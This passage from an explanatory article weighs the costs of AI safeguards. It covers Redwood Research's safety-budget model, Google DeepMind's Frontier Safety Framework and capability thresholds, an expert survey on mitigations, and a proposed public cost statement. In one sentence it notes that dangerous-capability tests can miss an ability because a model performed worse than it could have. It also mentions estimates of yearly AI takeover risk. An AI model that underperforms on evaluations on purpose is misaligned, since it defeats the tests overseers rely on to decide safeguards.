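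Redwood Research expects the model to work in two situations. In one, the developer shares the safety advocate's beliefs and values but has to hurry, perhaps because a more reckless competitor is a year behind. In the other, the developer cares less about the risk but will make concessions up to some limit and lets people who understand the risk choose the concessions. For example, valuable employees might threaten to quit unless the company adopts the measures they consider most effective.

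The model fails when the developer is trying to satisfy somebody with different beliefs. If politicians or the public mainly want to see a report, the developer will write the report, use up 4 of the 5 per cent in its budget and prevent two incidents instead of 19. Raising the budget to 6 per cent would let it add only the monitoring. In such cases an advocate has to consider a measure's cost and also how easily outsiders can understand it and check that the company has carried it out. Redwood Research thinks these cases may be the more important ones.

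A legal limit on total risk could in theory restore the efficient choice, because the company would look for the cheapest way to meet it. Redwood Research doubts this will happen. It expects companies to impose a yearly AI takeover risk of around 10 or 20 per cent, which regulators would never knowingly permit, so any official assessment showing an acceptable risk would probably be wrong.

The model implies that a developer with a bigger lead can give up more of it for safety. According to the post, this effect is weaker than it sounds because advances leak to competitors. Even so, the same lead also concentrates power, which Howard warns about in arguing against centralising AI.

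Like Leike's alignment taxes, the developer's idea of usefulness mostly covers costs that the developer itself bears. The hypothetical company could treat full retention as a $5 million expense, even if its users would value the lost privacy at $10 million.

### Waiting for a dangerous capability

Google DeepMind tries to avoid adopting burdensome safeguards before they are needed. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, defines critical capability levels, such as the ability to give substantial help with a serious cyberattack. The company tests its models for signs that they are approaching one of these levels. When a model reaches one, the framework calls for tighter security around the weights and for safeguards on deployment, and the company must review whether those safeguards are adequate before a general release.

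The tests have to give a warning early enough for engineers to build the safeguards. Under the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test again whenever effective computing power had grown sixfold, and after every three months of progress in further training. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level. The company planned to test more often and speed up work on safeguards, which burdened users far less than blocking their security questions would have.

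Waiting to add a safeguard until tests detect the dangerous ability can save money. If the safeguard would cost users $10 million a month in lost use and the ability arrives in 18 months, adding it now would waste up to $180 million. That saving is lost if the tests miss the ability and somebody uses it to do more than $180 million of damage before the safeguard is in place. Tests can miss an ability because the testers didn't give the model the right tools, or because the model performed worse than it could have.

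Reaching a threshold also shows only that a model could do serious harm. The company still needs one of the four decision rules to judge whether 30-day storage is a better response than a precise classifier. It also writes the thresholds itself. The framework's second version, from February 2025, acknowledges that some safeguards would have much less social value if other developers with equally capable models didn't adopt them, and treats those safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. That is reasonable if attackers can easily switch models, but it also gives every company a reason to wait for the others.

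### What the expert survey left out

Another way to choose between measures is to ask experts. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination. The experts rated how well 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk, and each chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

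The experts rated reporting safety incidents and sharing security information highest, with 70 to 91 per cent agreeing that it would be effective, depending on the risk. The figures were 70 to 86 per cent for risk assessments before deployment, 62 to 87 per cent for outside audits, and 51 to 84 per cent for filtering what users ask and what models answer. Almost two-thirds of the experts put outside audits in their top ten.

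At least 91 per cent of the experts accepted each measure as feasible, but the question was whether the science was mature enough, so an expert could call a measure feasible while thinking it far too expensive. The experts also had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. These assumptions remove much of what makes a safeguard costly in practice. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully consider costs, and warn that experts who agree a measure is effective do not necessarily support adopting it.

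Choosing ten measures forced the experts to set priorities, but each measure counted as one choice whatever it cost, so a policy protecting whistleblowers counted the same as screening every customer's identity. Some experts still mentioned costs in their comments, for example that filtering training data takes a lot of labour and could weaken a model's general abilities. Only about six of the 76 experts work in industry, where people might know most about these costs.

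The survey is still useful for a first selection of measures. Most of the eight it recommends put the work on developers and auditors and would rarely stop anyone from using a model. Filtering is the clear exception. A follow-up could give each expert a fixed budget and a list of each measure's costs, including lost use and lost privacy, and see whether the same measures still ranked highest.

### A public cost statement

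Regulators, customers and experts cannot apply any of these rules unless they know a safeguard's costs and who bears them. For each major safeguard, a developer could publish a short statement with the following fields.

| Field | What the developer would publish |
|---|---|
| Measure and purpose | What the safeguard does, which models it covers and which harm it should prevent |
| Baseline | What would happen without it, including what other companies' models already offer |
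| Money and delay | One-off and recurring expense, extra computing and days of delay |
| Lost ability | Test scores with and without the measure, including neighbouring subjects, with margins of error |
| Blocked use | The share of legitimate requests blocked in each field of work, and what users get instead |
| Privacy | What the company stores, for how long, who may read it and how many conversations they have read |
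| Fairness | Error rates by language, dialect and type of user |
| Power | Who gets the less restricted version, who decides, and how a rejected applicant can appeal |
| Side effects | Changes in other risks, as absolute numbers as well as percentages |
| Harm prevented | An estimate with a range, allowing for attackers who switch to another model |
| Unpriced losses | A list, with the value at which each would change the decision |
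| Decision | The rule applied, the alternatives rejected and the person or body responsible |
| Review | The date or test result that would lead the company to loosen, tighten or drop the measure |

Some of these entries, such as a list of the subjects on which a classifier makes the most mistakes, could help an attacker. The developer could give those entries to an outside auditor and publish only the totals and the auditor's opinion of them. Small developers could fill in fewer fields, since preparing the statement also costs money.

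For full retention, the hypothetical company would write under unpriced losses that storing everyone's conversations, instead of only those from flagged accounts, exposes another 19.6 million people and is worthwhile only if they value their privacy at less than 10 cents a year each. Under "Decision", a named executive would have to explain why the company chose full retention anyway.
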